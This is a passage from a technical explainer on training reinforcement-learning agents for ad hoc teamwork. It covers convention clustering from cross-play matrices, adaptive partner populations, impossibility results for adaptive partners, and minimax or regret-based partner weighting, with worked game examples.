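The algorithm then rescales the similarity matrix, computes its leading eigenvectors, and groups policies with similar values in those eigenvectors. In this example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every policy. The second is positive for P1 and P2 and negative for P3 and P4, which separates the two conventions.

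The user has to choose the number of conventions, $q$, and the eigenvalues can help. Here they are 1, 0.79, 0.02 and 0.02, and the large drop after the second suggests two conventions. Sriraman and colleagues instead used their knowledge of each task to set $q$ to 8 for the matching game, 6 for the landmark task and 5 for Task-Relay.

The second way is to approximate the matrix as a product of smaller ones:

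$$X \approx ZWZ^\top, \qquad \bar{X}_{ij} = \sum_s Z_{is}\, w_s\, Z_{js}$$

$Z_{is}$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly policy $i$ belongs to convention $s$. $W$ is a diagonal matrix, and its entry $w_s$ is the return when two policies both follow convention $s$. An optimiser adjusts $Z$ and $W$ to reduce the squared error, while gradually pushing each membership towards 0 or 1. For the example, the result is

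$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

This grouping predicts a return of 0.95 within the first group, 0.55 within the second and 0 between the two, with a mean squared error of about 0.004. Swapping P2 and P3 would raise the error to at least 0.20.

Both methods give each policy a single label, even if it can play two conventions. If a fifth policy earned 0.9 with P1 and P2 and 0.5 with P3 and P4, an even split of its memberships would predict only about 0.48 with P1, because the factorisation requires a policy's memberships to add up to 1. This limitation should do little harm when all the policies are fixed. Sriraman and colleagues note that a different formula for the memberships could allow overlap.

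### When the factorisation fails

According to Sriraman and colleagues, the diagonal $W$ assumes that a policy's compatibility with one convention is independent of its compatibility with another, and that any two policies in the same convention work well together. They say their own tasks approximately meet both assumptions.

The four-corner task breaks the first assumption. A policy heading for A earns 6 with one heading for C or D, even though they have different destinations. No number of conventions can fix this. To see why, add up the returns within the pairs {A, B} and {C, D}, and subtract the returns between the two pairs. Under the factorisation, the result would be

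$$\sum_s w_s\,(Z_{As} + Z_{Bs} - Z_{Cs} - Z_{Ds})^2$$

which cannot be negative if every convention's value is zero or more. In the actual matrix, the result is $36 - 48 = -12$, so no exact factorisation exists.

Tasks with distinct roles violate the second assumption. Suppose one kind of cook only handles onions and another only handles plates. A team with one of each scores 1, while a team with two of the same kind scores 0. The factorisation can predict 0 for two onion cooks only if they have no membership in any convention with a positive value, but then it also predicts 0 for an onion cook with a plate cook. A matrix $W$ with nonzero off-diagonal entries could represent this case by assigning a value to a pair of different groups.

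Spectral clustering does better here because it groups all the onion cooks together, since they have the same row. But the members of each group are alike only in needing the same kind of partner, and they would fail as a team. The problem goes away if the environment assigns the roles and each agent can see its own role, because a single policy can then learn both.

### Giving each convention equal weight

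Once the policies have labels, developers can control how often an agent trains with each convention. Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a matching game with four conventions of equal value. The conventions covered 1, 1, 2 and 6 actions, and any two actions within a convention were compatible.

If two players choose among the ten actions at random, they both choose from the largest convention 36% of the time, from the two-action convention 4% of the time, and from each single-action convention 1% of the time. Self-play begins with mostly random actions, so the largest convention is much easier to discover. As expected, it dominated the population, and only a few policies followed the rarest conventions.

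To correct this, Sriraman and colleagues first picked a convention uniformly at random and then picked a policy from it. If there are four conventions and only one of 40 policies follows a particular one, this method raises that convention's share of episodes from 2.5% under ordinary sampling to 25%.

The agents were tested with four hand-written partners, one for each convention. Rebalancing improved returns by up to 40% with both spectral clustering and k-means, a simpler method that groups the rows of the matrix directly. Matrix factorisation produced less equal shares and a smaller gain. The results from this game therefore give no reason to use anything more elaborate than k-means.

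All three methods improved on ordinary sampling at every value of $q$ tested, and did best when $q$ was correct. If $q$ is too low, some conventions must share a label. For example, if the two single-action conventions shared one of three labels, each might appear in only a sixth of episodes instead of a quarter. If $q$ is too high, a convention that splits into two groups appears too often. Matrix factorisation coped best when $q$ was too high, perhaps because it can leave unneeded groups empty.

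The size of the gain depends on future partners being equally likely to follow any convention, which was true of the test partners by design. Sriraman and colleagues argue that people's preferences may differ from those that emerge in self-play, which is a good reason to distrust the original proportions. But it doesn't show that equal proportions are right, and if most real partners follow the common convention, rebalancing could make the agent worse with them. Rebalancing also can't add a convention that no training run discovered. If only one or two policies follow a rare convention, rebalancing makes the agent train with them repeatedly, and it may learn their quirks along with the convention.

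## Choosing and building the adaptive partners

An adaptive partner could respond to the other agent in countless ways. It might switch strategies after one round or after fifty, or only when the agent repeats a particular sequence of moves. A training population can contain only a few of these possibilities, and Loftin and Oliehoek proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) that no agent could learn to cooperate with all of them. Developers therefore have to choose which kinds of adaptation the agent should be ready for.

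### Leading a teammate with a known rule

The simplest choice is to assume that the partner adapts by one known rule. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, studied a teammate that always plays the best response to what the agent has been doing. This invented game shows how an agent can take advantage of that. Both players receive the number in the table:

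| | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y | Teammate plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays X | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent plays Y | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent plays Z | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The teammate chooses whatever would have been best against the agent's last action, so it copies that action in the next round. Suppose both players start with X, which earns 6 points a round. Neither can gain by changing alone, so two players who both followed the teammate's rule would keep playing X forever.

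An agent that knows the rule can do better. If it switches directly to Z, it earns nothing in the first round and 10 points in every later round. It can also play Y first, earning 4 points while the teammate still plays X, and then play Z, earning 7 while the teammate plays Y. Over the first two rounds, staying with X earns 12 points, playing Y first earns 11 and switching directly earns 10. After three rounds, playing Y first is ahead of staying with X by 21 points to 18. Stone and colleagues gave an algorithm for finding the best sequence of actions in games like this. *Leading ad hoc agents in joint action settings with multiple teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) extended the problem to larger teams whose members respond only to their most recent observations.

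These plans depend heavily on the teammate's rule. Under fictitious play (unrelated to Fictitious Co-Play), the teammate instead responds to the average of all the agent's past actions. After 100 rounds of X, the agent would have to play Z for 58 rounds, earning nothing, before the teammate changed its action. An agent that expected a response after one round would probably decide that this teammate was fixed.

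Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, criticised the early work on leading for assuming that the teammates' behaviour was "fixed and known". Their agent has a list of possible partner types, each of which is a complete rule for choosing actions from the history of play. It updates the probability of each type $\theta$ after observing the history $H$:

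$$\Pr(\theta \mid H) = \frac{L(H \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} L(H \mid \theta')\, P(\theta')}$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the agent's initial belief and $L(H \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a partner of that type would have acted as this one did. The agent plans its actions using these probabilities. Because a type can depend on the whole history, the list can include partners that learn or that reason about the agent. When people played repeated prisoner's dilemma with the agent at a science exhibition, the agent influenced what they expected of it, and both sides ended up cooperating. This method allows a wider choice of adaptation rules, but somebody still has to choose which ones to list.

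### Why no agent can handle every adaptive partner

Loftin and Oliehoek asked whether a learning algorithm could avoid this choice altogether. In their setting, Alice and Bob play the same matrix game infinitely many times. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Her goal is to do as well in the long run as the best of a finite set $E$ of simple strategies, such as always playing one particular action. Her shortfall is her adaptive regret:

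$$\mathcal{R}(\pi, \phi) = \max_{e \in E} V(e, \phi) - V(\pi, \phi)$$

$V(\pi, \phi)$ is Alice's long-run average payoff when she follows strategy $\pi$ and Bob follows $\phi$. The comparison accounts for the fact that Bob would have behaved differently if Alice had followed $e$ from the start.

Some partners make low regret impossible for an obvious reason, which is that they never forgive a mistake. Loftin and Oliehoek give this example:

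| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays 1 for as long as Alice does, but switches permanently to 3 if she ever plays 2. Another does the same with 1 and 2 swapped. Alice could average 2 with either Bob if she knew which one she had. Since her first move may trigger the switch, the best she can guarantee is an average of 1.5, by choosing one action at random and always playing it.

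They therefore considered only partners that always forgive. They call Bob's strategy open-ended if each simple strategy $e$ has a long-run value $\mu_e$ that Alice can obtain after any history $h$:

$$V(e, \phi \mid h) = \mu_e$$

The condition is that Alice gets $\mu_e$ in the long run if she commits to $e$ from now on, whatever she has done before. Fictitious play meets this condition in fully cooperative games with finitely many actions. Earlier algorithms could guarantee low regret under a stricter condition that also limits how long Alice needs to test a strategy before she learns its value. Fictitious play has no such limit. In the previous example, the agent needed 58 rounds to get its teammate to switch actions after 100 rounds of X, and would need 572 after 1,000.

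Forgiveness turns out not to be enough. For any $N \ge 3$, there is a game with $N$ actions per player in which, for every learning algorithm, some open-ended Bob causes a regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as we like. The game used in the proof is simple: the players earn 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. With eight actions, as in *ConventionPlay*'s matching game, the bound is about 0.28, or more than a quarter of the best possible payoff. It approaches one half as the number of actions grows.

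The proof uses the fact that Alice must either eventually settle on one action or keep switching forever. If she always settles, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly done so. From then on, if Alice's previous action was the one she was least likely to settle on, he matches it. Otherwise, he continues at random. She has at most a $1/N$ chance of having settled on that action, so she will probably earn only $1/N$ a round, although she would have earned 1 a round by always playing it.

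Now suppose Alice never stops switching. Bob knows her algorithm, so he can predict with high confidence how long she will stay with each action. He plays at random for that long and would start matching her if she stayed any longer. Any action would earn her 1 a round if she stayed with it long enough, but she nearly always switches too early. If Alice tests each action for longer, Bob waits longer too. An algorithm that sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't is still vulnerable, because Bob can use whichever of these strategies hurts it more.

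Bob is a very unusual teammate because he has studied Alice's algorithm and uses this knowledge to avoid cooperating with her. For algorithms that may or may not settle, he might also need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable, open-ended partner. Their result therefore shows that a guarantee of cooperation needs some assumption about how partners adapt, and that willingness to forgive is too weak an assumption. It doesn't show that ordinary adaptive partners are hard to work with.

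They suggested two alternatives, both of which require Bob to have a sensible reason for adapting. In the first, Bob uses the simplest strategy that does as well as possible given his beliefs about Alice. If he is certain that she will always play 1, he has no reason to prepare a punishment for playing 2, because always playing 1 himself is simpler and earns just as much. If he thinks she is equally likely to play either action, a strategy that responds to her is worth the extra complexity.

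The other alternative is the hierarchy of levels described earlier, with an upper limit on Bob's level. This rules out the Bob in the proof unless his strategy is a best response to something Alice might plausibly do. Loftin and Oliehoek left finding algorithms with guarantees under either assumption to future work. *ConventionPlay*, which Loftin co-wrote, and *NestRL* both adopt the hierarchy, but test it by experiment and don't prove a limit on regret.

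### Partners that already cooperate with each other

Another approach makes assumptions about how well partners perform, but not about how they adapt. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) consider games of fixed length in which players may have different, private payoffs. They call a population socially intelligent if its members are consistent and compatible. A member is consistent if it nearly always earns almost as much as it would have by playing the best single action against the same sequence of moves. Members are compatible if any two of them together do about as well as they would in some efficient equilibrium of the game.

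An agent can steer a consistent partner. Suppose two players earn 2 points each if both play A, 1 point each if both play B, and nothing otherwise. If the agent always plays A, its partner loses 2 points whenever it plays B, so a partner whose average regret is at most 0.1 can play B in no more than 5% of rounds. Without this steering, two consistent players can settle on B and stay there, even though both would earn more if they played A.

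A newcomer can still fail with a partner that meets both conditions. For example, members of a population might begin each game with an agreed sequence of moves to signal their goals. If a newcomer gets the sequence wrong, its partner switches to a cautious strategy for the rest of the game. This partner meets both conditions, but a newcomer can't work out the sequence in advance.

Loftin and colleagues let the agent study records of members of the partner population playing with each other. Copying a member for the whole game would require exponentially more records as the game gets longer, because a member's actions can depend on everything that came before. Their agent copies a member only until the pair's average play is close to an efficient solution, then commits to a strategy that gives any consistent partner a reason to keep cooperating or to move to something better. This takes far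 fewer records.

These assumptions don't fit a mixed population well. A fixed partner that plays B against an agent that always plays A loses 2 points in every round, so it isn't consistent. The same is true of an adaptive partner that doesn't know A. Both kinds are common when people or programs have limited skills, so developers need a different way to describe partners if they want to prepare an agent for them.

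### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In the theory above, a strategy is any rule for choosing actions from the history of play, so a learning algorithm is also a strategy. A neural network partner can adapt by switching among behaviours it has already learned or by changing its weights to learn new ones. A cook who knows three recipes can switch between them in seconds, but may need many attempts to learn a fourth.

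The adaptive partners in *ConventionPlay* and *NestRL* have frozen weights and adapt through memory. In *ConventionPlay*, they adapt within one episode. *NestRL* groups episodes into rounds of five with the same partner, and the partner's memory of the interaction lasts for the whole round, so the partner may start the second episode differently because of what happened in the first.

Other researchers have tried to influence partners whose weights do change. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) accounts for how its actions will affect the other agent's next learning update. According to Sriraman and colleagues, LOLA needs a model of the other agent's learning process. They note that a later method, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), doesn't need this model but must interact repeatedly with a specific partner and reset that partner's learning several times.

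A developer who controls both agents in a simulation can meet these requirements. They are much harder to meet in ad hoc teamwork, where the agent may have only one short episode with a stranger. Freezing the partners' weights makes the problem easier, but the agent then never practises with a partner that learns a new convention while they work together.

### Partners that can follow every convention

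The most direct way to build an adaptive partner is to train it with all the fixed ones. Sriraman and colleagues did this for SyKLRBR, one of the methods they compared with *ConventionPlay*. SyKLRBR comes from Cui and colleagues' work on Hanabi, where the hierarchy starts from a random policy. All the levels train at the same time and regularly exchange their latest weights. The final agent trains alongside them, learning a best response to the whole hierarchy but playing most often with the top two levels.

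Sriraman and colleagues replaced the random policy with their population of fixed partners. The level 1 partners then learn a best response to all the fixed partners, weighted equally, so they practise every convention in the population.

*NestRL* uses a similar arrangement in its "homogeneous" setting. Biswas and colleagues wrote three level-0 cooks by hand, each of which prepares one recipe by taking the shortest path to its next task. Every level-1 partner trains with all three cooks, so it can help with any recipe. The partners differ only in the random seed used for training. The researchers trained ten of them for the final agent to practise with and another ten for testing. They used the same method in a foraging game, where two agents must be next to the same fruit and pick it up together. In that game, the level-1 partners succeeded in 93–95% of episodes with the fixed partners they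 had trained with.

### Limiting what each partner can follow

*ConventionPlay* instead limits what each adaptive partner learns. In the April version, Sriraman and colleagues did this by capping the value of the conventions that the partner practised. They measured each fixed policy's self-play return and chose several target returns, evenly spaced from the lowest to the highest. For each target, they made the fixed policy with the closest return the "anchor" for one adaptive partner, which trained on a sample of the policies that scored no higher than its anchor.

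Suppose conventions A, B and C are worth 1, 0.4 and 0.7. Three evenly spaced caps would produce one partner that practises only B, one that practises B and C, and one that practises all three. Apart from accidents of sampling, a partner that knows one convention also knows every worse one. The final agent could therefore try the conventions from best to worst, stopping at the first one its partner follows. But it would never meet a partner that knows A and B without C.

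The cap doesn't help when conventions have the same return. If every policy has the same self-play return, every policy is below every cap, and all the adaptive partners train on the same pool. Small differences in skill don't solve the problem. Suppose eight equally good conventions have five policies each, and returns vary from 0.94 to 0.96 because some training runs went slightly better. A cap of 0.95 excludes about half of the policies but probably leaves some from every convention. The partner still learns all eight, with less practice at some. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledged that the method could not distinguish conventions with similar returns.

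The October version removes this dependence on returns by using the convention labels from the cross-play matrix. For each adaptive partner, Sriraman and colleagues choose a random capability set $\mathcal{K}_i$ within the size limits mentioned earlier:

$$1 < |\mathcal{K}_i| < q$$

They train the partner as a best response to $m$ policies drawn from each convention in the set, so that it gets equal practice with every convention it is meant to know. With conventions A, B and C, the possible capability sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, regardless of what each convention is worth.

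The number of possible sets grows quickly, from 25 with five conventions to 56 with six and 246 with eight, so training a partner for each one soon takes a lot of compute. Sriraman and colleagues start with sets of two conventions, then move on to sets of three, and so on until they have enough partners. They intend the population to range from partners that can use only two conventions to partners that can use nearly all of them.

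That depends on the size of the population. Eight conventions form 28 different pairs, so if the procedure uses every pair before moving on to sets of three, no partner in a population of 28 would know more than two conventions. A random set of $k$ conventions out of $q$ includes any particular one with probability $k/q$, so only a quarter of those partners would know the best convention. If every set contained seven conventions, seven-eighths of the partners would know it, and the agent would have much more reason to begin with it.

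A capability set also describes what a partner practised, which may differ from what it learned. In the landmark task, a partner trained with two landmarks might learn to head for whichever one the other agent is approaching. Or it might learn the simpler rule of moving in the same direction as the other agent, which could work at landmarks it never trained on.

Biswas and colleagues made such accidents less likely in their heterogeneous setting by giving each type of partner its own ingredients. They doubled the number of recipes to six and divided them into three pairs, with no ingredient appearing in more than one pair. Each level-1 partner trains only with the two fixed cooks for one pair, so it never learns to handle the ingredients for the other four recipes. They trained ten partners of each type for practice and ten more for testing, 60 in all.

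This variety is narrower than in *ConventionPlay*. Six recipes could form 15 pairs, but *NestRL* uses only three, which don't overlap. Once the final agent sees its partner use an onion, it can tell which two recipes the partner can make. In *ConventionPlay*, finding out that a partner can play one convention leaves the rest of its capability set uncertain. The recipes in *NestRL* also all earn the same reward for a finished dish, so the agent has to find a recipe its partner can make but never has to get the partner to adopt a better one. The April version's cap on returns could not have produced these partners, because it can't separate recipes that earn the same reward.

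### Partners that wait

To examine what their level-1 partners had learned, Biswas and colleagues paired them with the fixed cooks. They counted a partner as committed when it first picked up an ingredient for the recipe that eventually went on the plate. The partner committed after the fixed cook in 85.5% of episodes in the homogeneous setting, with a median gap of 5 steps, and in 94.0% of episodes in the heterogeneous setting, with a median gap of 16 steps.

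Waiting makes sense with a cook that will never change its recipe. A partner that waits loses a few steps, while one that guesses wrong may ruin the dish by putting the wrong ingredient on the shared plate. Biswas and colleagues suggest that waiting was more common in the heterogeneous setting because the partner had more to infer. But each partner there had trained with only two fixed cooks, compared with three in the homogeneous setting, so it had fewer possibilities to distinguish. The heterogeneous kitchen was also larger, and episodes lasted 80 steps instead of 40. The extra walking in a larger kitchen could explain at least part of the longer delay.

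They also expected partners to succeed more often when they waited, but found no significant difference:

| Setting | Success when the partner waited | Success when it committed first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 87.9% | 86.2% | 0.64 |
| Heterogeneous | 92.6% | 84.4% | 0.10 |

This is weak evidence that waiting doesn't help. Partners rarely committed first, so the lower success rates come from only about 94 episodes in the homogeneous setting and 32 in the heterogeneous one. The comparison also leaves out episodes where nothing reached the plate. Most importantly, the partners chose when to wait. Biswas and colleagues think partners went first in the episodes where their choice happened to match the fixed cook's recipe. To measure the value of waiting, they would have to make partners commit early in randomly chosen episodes.

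The habit affects the final agent. A level-1 partner has only worked with cooks who decide the recipe, so it has learned to follow and has not practised making proposals. When conventions differ in value, it will probably follow an agent to a worse one as readily as to a better one, because refusing never changed what its training partners did. A person would be more likely to object or suggest something else. Biswas and colleagues accept that people may adapt in ways their trained partners don't, and plan to base future partners on human behaviour.

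### Hand-written partners

Developers can also write adaptive partners by hand, which lets them decide exactly what information each one has and when it changes its behavior. Sriraman and colleagues did this for testing but not for training. In the matching game, they used a "stubborn tit-for-tat" partner. It has a default action and one alternative. It plays the default until it observes the agent playing the alternative, then switches to the alternative for the rest of the episode.

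Unlike the partners that Biswas and colleagues observed, this one starts with a convention of its own, so the agent has to get it to switch. The partner will switch only to certain actions, but a single round of the right one is enough. In the earlier example with conventions worth 1 and 0.4, the agent needed at least a 12% chance that its partner would switch to justify a three-round probe. With a one-round probe, that falls to 3.5%. However, the partner never returns to its default, so an agent that happens to move it to a worse convention is stuck there.

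The hand-written partners in the other two tasks switch differently. In the landmark task, the partner drives towards its default landmark for a fixed period. It may then change course if the agent is closest to the other landmark the partner knows, so the agent has to hold its position until the partner can respond. In Task-Relay, the partner never proposes a manufacturing method, so an agent that waits for it to choose will wait for the whole episode. The partner never opposes the agent's choice and works competently if it knows the chosen method, but some of these partners know only one.

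## Training the final agent against the mix

Once the fixed and adaptive partners are ready, the final agent trains with both. The October 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* by Sriraman and colleagues sets out the whole algorithm, which comes down to six steps:

1. Train the fixed partners in self-play and freeze them.
2. Sort them into conventions using their cross-play returns.
3. Pick a random capability set.
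4. Train an adaptive partner with fixed partners from that set, and freeze it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough adaptive partners.
6. Combine the fixed and adaptive partners into one population, and train the final agent as a best response to it.

In the last step, the program repeatedly draws a partner at random from the combined population, and the agent plays an episode with that partner without knowing which one it is. After each batch of episodes, the program updates the agent's network but not the partners' networks. *NestRL* trains its final agent the same way but without the fixed partners.

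### Inside the loop

Both works make the adjustment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A second network, the value network, predicts how much reward is still to come at each step. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of an action is how much better things went than predicted. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely by maximising

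$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(r_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the agent gains nothing from raising an action's probability by more than 20% in one update, which keeps a lucky batch from changing the policy too much. The first move of a successful probe earns nothing immediately, but the later rewards count towards its advantage, so PPO can learn to make it more often.

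The agent has to try a probe by chance before it can learn from one. PPO includes a bonus for keeping the agent's actions random, and Sriraman and colleagues set it 10 times higher for best responses than for self-play in Task-Relay, and 25 times higher in the landmark task. The larger bonus probably helps the agent keep trying conventions that its partner isn't using.

The agent also needs to remember what it has tried. In the matching game, it observes its partner's last three actions. If the partner keeps playing B, the agent observes the same three actions after a failed three-round probe as it did before. An agent with no other memory might keep probing. The LSTM summarizes the whole episode in 128 numbers, so it can record that the partner has already ignored A.

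To help the agent identify its partner, the value network has an auxiliary head, an extra output that predicts which training partner the agent is playing with. The training program has the partner's index $i$, so it can train the head to reduce the usual classification loss, $-\log q(i)$, where $q(i)$ is the probability the head gives to that partner. The agent doesn't need this output after training, when its partner will be new and unlabeled.

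The published settings list a feed-forward value network, separate from the policy network that contains the LSTM. If the two share no layers, the head can't improve the agent's memory directly. It can only make the value predictions more accurate, which would give PPO better estimates of which actions helped.

The head also gives the agent no reward for finding out more about its partner. Two adaptive partners can look identical until the agent tries a convention that only one of them knows. PACE, a method that Biswas and colleagues compare with their own, gives the agent a small bonus when its memory makes the partner easier to identify. *NestRL* uses the same network without the labels or the bonus, and learns what to remember from the task reward alone. When both trained with adaptive partners that could make every recipe, PACE succeeded in 83% of test episodes and *NestRL* in 82%. Labels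 therefore made little difference in that kitchen, but knowing exactly who the partner was would not have helped much there anyway.

### The adaptive share

Because *ConventionPlay* draws every partner with equal probability, the share of episodes with an adaptive partner depends only on the number of fixed partners, $N_0$, and adaptive ones, $N_1$:

$$p = \frac{N_1}{N_0 + N_1}$$

Sriraman and colleagues use 40 fixed partners in the matching game and train the final agent for 1.6 million rounds, or 80,000 episodes. The table shows what would happen with different numbers of adaptive partners.

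| Adaptive partners | Adaptive share | Episodes with each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 1,778 |
| 10 | 20% | 1,600 |
| 40 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 120 | 75% | 500 |

The adaptive share depends on how many fixed and how many adaptive partners developers train, and they choose both numbers for other reasons. Suppose they have 40 partners of each kind and train another 40 fixed ones in the hope of finding a rare convention. The adaptive share falls from 50% to 33%, even though they still expect the agent to meet the same partners. In the April version, Sriraman and colleagues recommended about as many adaptive partners as there are conventions. With eight conventions and 40 fixed partners, the adaptive share would be 17%.

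Even when a large share of partners are adaptive, few may be worth steering to the best convention. With 40 fixed partners and the 28 two-convention partners from the earlier example, the adaptive share is 41%, but only about 10% of the population can play the best convention, slightly below the probing threshold in the earlier worked example.

Developers could set the share directly by choosing between the two groups with any probability they want, then drawing a partner from the chosen group. This is the same idea as giving each convention equal weight, but the published algorithm doesn't apply it to the two groups. Sriraman and colleagues don't report how many adaptive partners their final agents trained with in the main experiments, so the share for those results is unknown.

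In tests with adaptive partners the agent had not met, coordination efficiency rose substantially as adaptive partners were added to the training mix, up to a moderate number, and then levelled off. Coordination efficiency is the return obtained with a partner divided by the best return obtainable with that partner. The point where efficiency levelled off depended on the task and on the method used to sort the conventions.

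This sweep doesn't show why more partners helped. A larger adaptive group is more varied but also takes up more of the training episodes. That share rises more slowly as the group grows. With 40 fixed partners, the first 40 adaptive ones raise it from 0% to 50%, and the next 40 only to 67%. Because the algorithm uses up small capability sets first, a larger group may also contain partners that know more conventions. Holding the share at 50% while changing the number of partners would separate the effect of variety from that of more practice with adaptive partners. The sweep also reports efficiency only with adaptive partners, so it doesn't show whether a larger adaptive group makes the agent worse with fixed ones.

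### Choosing the weights for the worst case

Equal weights are a guess about who the agent will meet. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, instead choose the weights that are worst for the agent. If $\beta_i$ is the probability of drawing partner $i$, their agent solves

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\beta} \sum_i \beta_i\, J(\pi, \pi_i)$$

Training starts with equal weights on all partners. The program estimates the agent's return with each partner, shifts weight towards the partners with which the agent does badly, and improves the agent's policy as the weights change. An exact solution has the highest possible worst-case return over the training partners.

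One hopeless partner could receive all the weight and teach the agent nothing. Villin and colleagues therefore also try a version that uses regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return obtainable with that partner. A hopeless partner causes no regret, because no agent could get a higher return with it.

This choice matters a great deal for a mixed population. In the earlier worked example, following earned 8 points with either kind of partner, while probing earned 6.8 with a fixed one and 17 with an adaptive one. An agent that maximises its worst return should always follow, because probing could earn only 6.8. But following has a regret of 9 points with an adaptive partner, while probing has a regret of only 1.2 with a fixed one. An agent choosing between these two strategies would therefore minimise its worst expected regret by probing 88% of the time, which limits the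 regret to about 1.1 points with either partner. The worst weights for this agent put 12% on the adaptive partner, which is the probing threshold, where following and probing earn the same on average.

The first experiment by Villin and colleagues had a similar result. They used three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The nine training partners included some that always did the same thing and others that responded to the agent, such as tit-for-tat. The test used 512 random variations on these partners.

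| Training weights | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Worst case for return | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst case for regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |

The worst partner for return was one that always defected, and the weights moved entirely onto it. The agent learned to defect, which guaranteed it 3 points, but it got no practice with partners that cooperate and never learned how to respond to them. The test also paired each agent with a copy of itself. This would explain the regret of 9, because two copies that always defect earn 3 points each, when they could have earned 12 each by cooperating.

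Worst-case weights did much better in a cooking game with two kitchens, where each delivered soup was worth 20 points. Villin and colleagues trained ten partners that differed in their concern for the other player's reward and their aversion to penalties, then trained another ten for testing. With the test partners, the agent trained to maximize its worst return averaged 196 points, the one trained to minimize its worst regret averaged 172, and the one trained with equal weights averaged 151. Their worst returns were 66, 65 and 34, respectively.

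Surprisingly, equal weights also gave a lower average with the training partners, even though they are supposed to maximise that average. In one kitchen, the agent trained with equal weights made almost no progress in at least one pairing. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing weights acted as a curriculum, giving the agent more practice where it was struggling. The gain from changing weights may therefore come as much from easier learning as from a better objective.

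Regret takes a lot of compute to calculate because it depends on the best possible return with every partner. Villin and colleagues estimated each of these returns by training a separate agent for 10 million steps, and suspect that errors in the estimates hurt the regret version's performance. *ConventionPlay* already has some of this information. A fixed partner's self-play return is a reasonable estimate of its best return, and for an adaptive partner, developers can use the highest return it gets with any policy from its capability set.

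### Generating partners to expose weaknesses

Changing the weights can't help if the population contains no partner that exposes a particular weakness. *ROTATE* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) therefore creates new partners as the agent learns. It trains each new partner alongside that partner's best response and rewards the partner for causing the current agent high regret. The agent then trains with partners drawn uniformly from all those generated so far, and the process repeats.

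Measuring regret only from the start of the game would reward the kind of sabotage that CoMeDi's mixed-play is meant to discourage. Wang and colleagues use a similar remedy. They also have the partner's best response take over from situations that arose in games with the agent, so the partner has to cooperate well from there too.

Wang and colleagues tested *ROTATE* in a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, and it beat all the other methods in five of the six tasks. However, the competing methods that generate partners in advance kept their original training budgets, and Wang and colleagues found them hard to scale up. In the later *JaxAHT* comparison, which used equal budgets, *ROTATE* had no such clear lead. The *ROTATE* agent usually did worse when it stopped practising with earlier partners, probably because it forgot how to work with them.

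*ROTATE* would need some changes to produce the adaptive partners described earlier. Wang and colleagues assume that partners have no memory and act only on the current state. Such a partner could head for whichever landmark the agent is closest to, but it couldn't switch in response to the agent having played A for the last three rounds. Giving the partners memory would allow this, and regret would then favour partners that would switch to a better convention if the agent tried it. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

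### One policy or several

Even with a good population, the agent may settle on a single compromise policy that treats every partner alike. An adaptive policy needs a memory that distinguishes partners and a way to act on that memory. Early in training the agent has neither, so improving one may bring little reward until the other improves too. The compromise policy is much easier to find, and small changes to it may only make it worse.

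In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) use a small signalling game to demonstrate the problem. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob then guesses the number or passes. A correct guess earns the team 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and a pass scores 0. Bob then sees the answer. Each Alice has her own code for matching letters to numbers.

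Bob loses half a point on average if he guesses at random, so a Bob who can't learn the code should always pass. But if he passes only the first time he sees each letter, and uses the answer to decode that letter after that, he can expect about 12 points. The ordinary best response did about as well as Ni and colleagues' method when it trained with only a few Alices. As the number of Alices grew, it did worse than their method and settled into a static policy.

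The TBS method groups training partners by how well they score together and trains one specialist policy for each group. It also trains a network for each group, and a general one for all of them, to predict the partner's next subgoal, such as picking up an onion. During play, TBS chooses the group whose predictions have been closest to those of the general network and switches to that group's specialist.

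Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven Overcooked kitchens. It did at least as well as a single best response in six of them, and in all seven when each agent could see only part of the kitchen. In one difficult kitchen, increasing the number of training partners from 5 to 75 improved both methods, but it improved TBS more.

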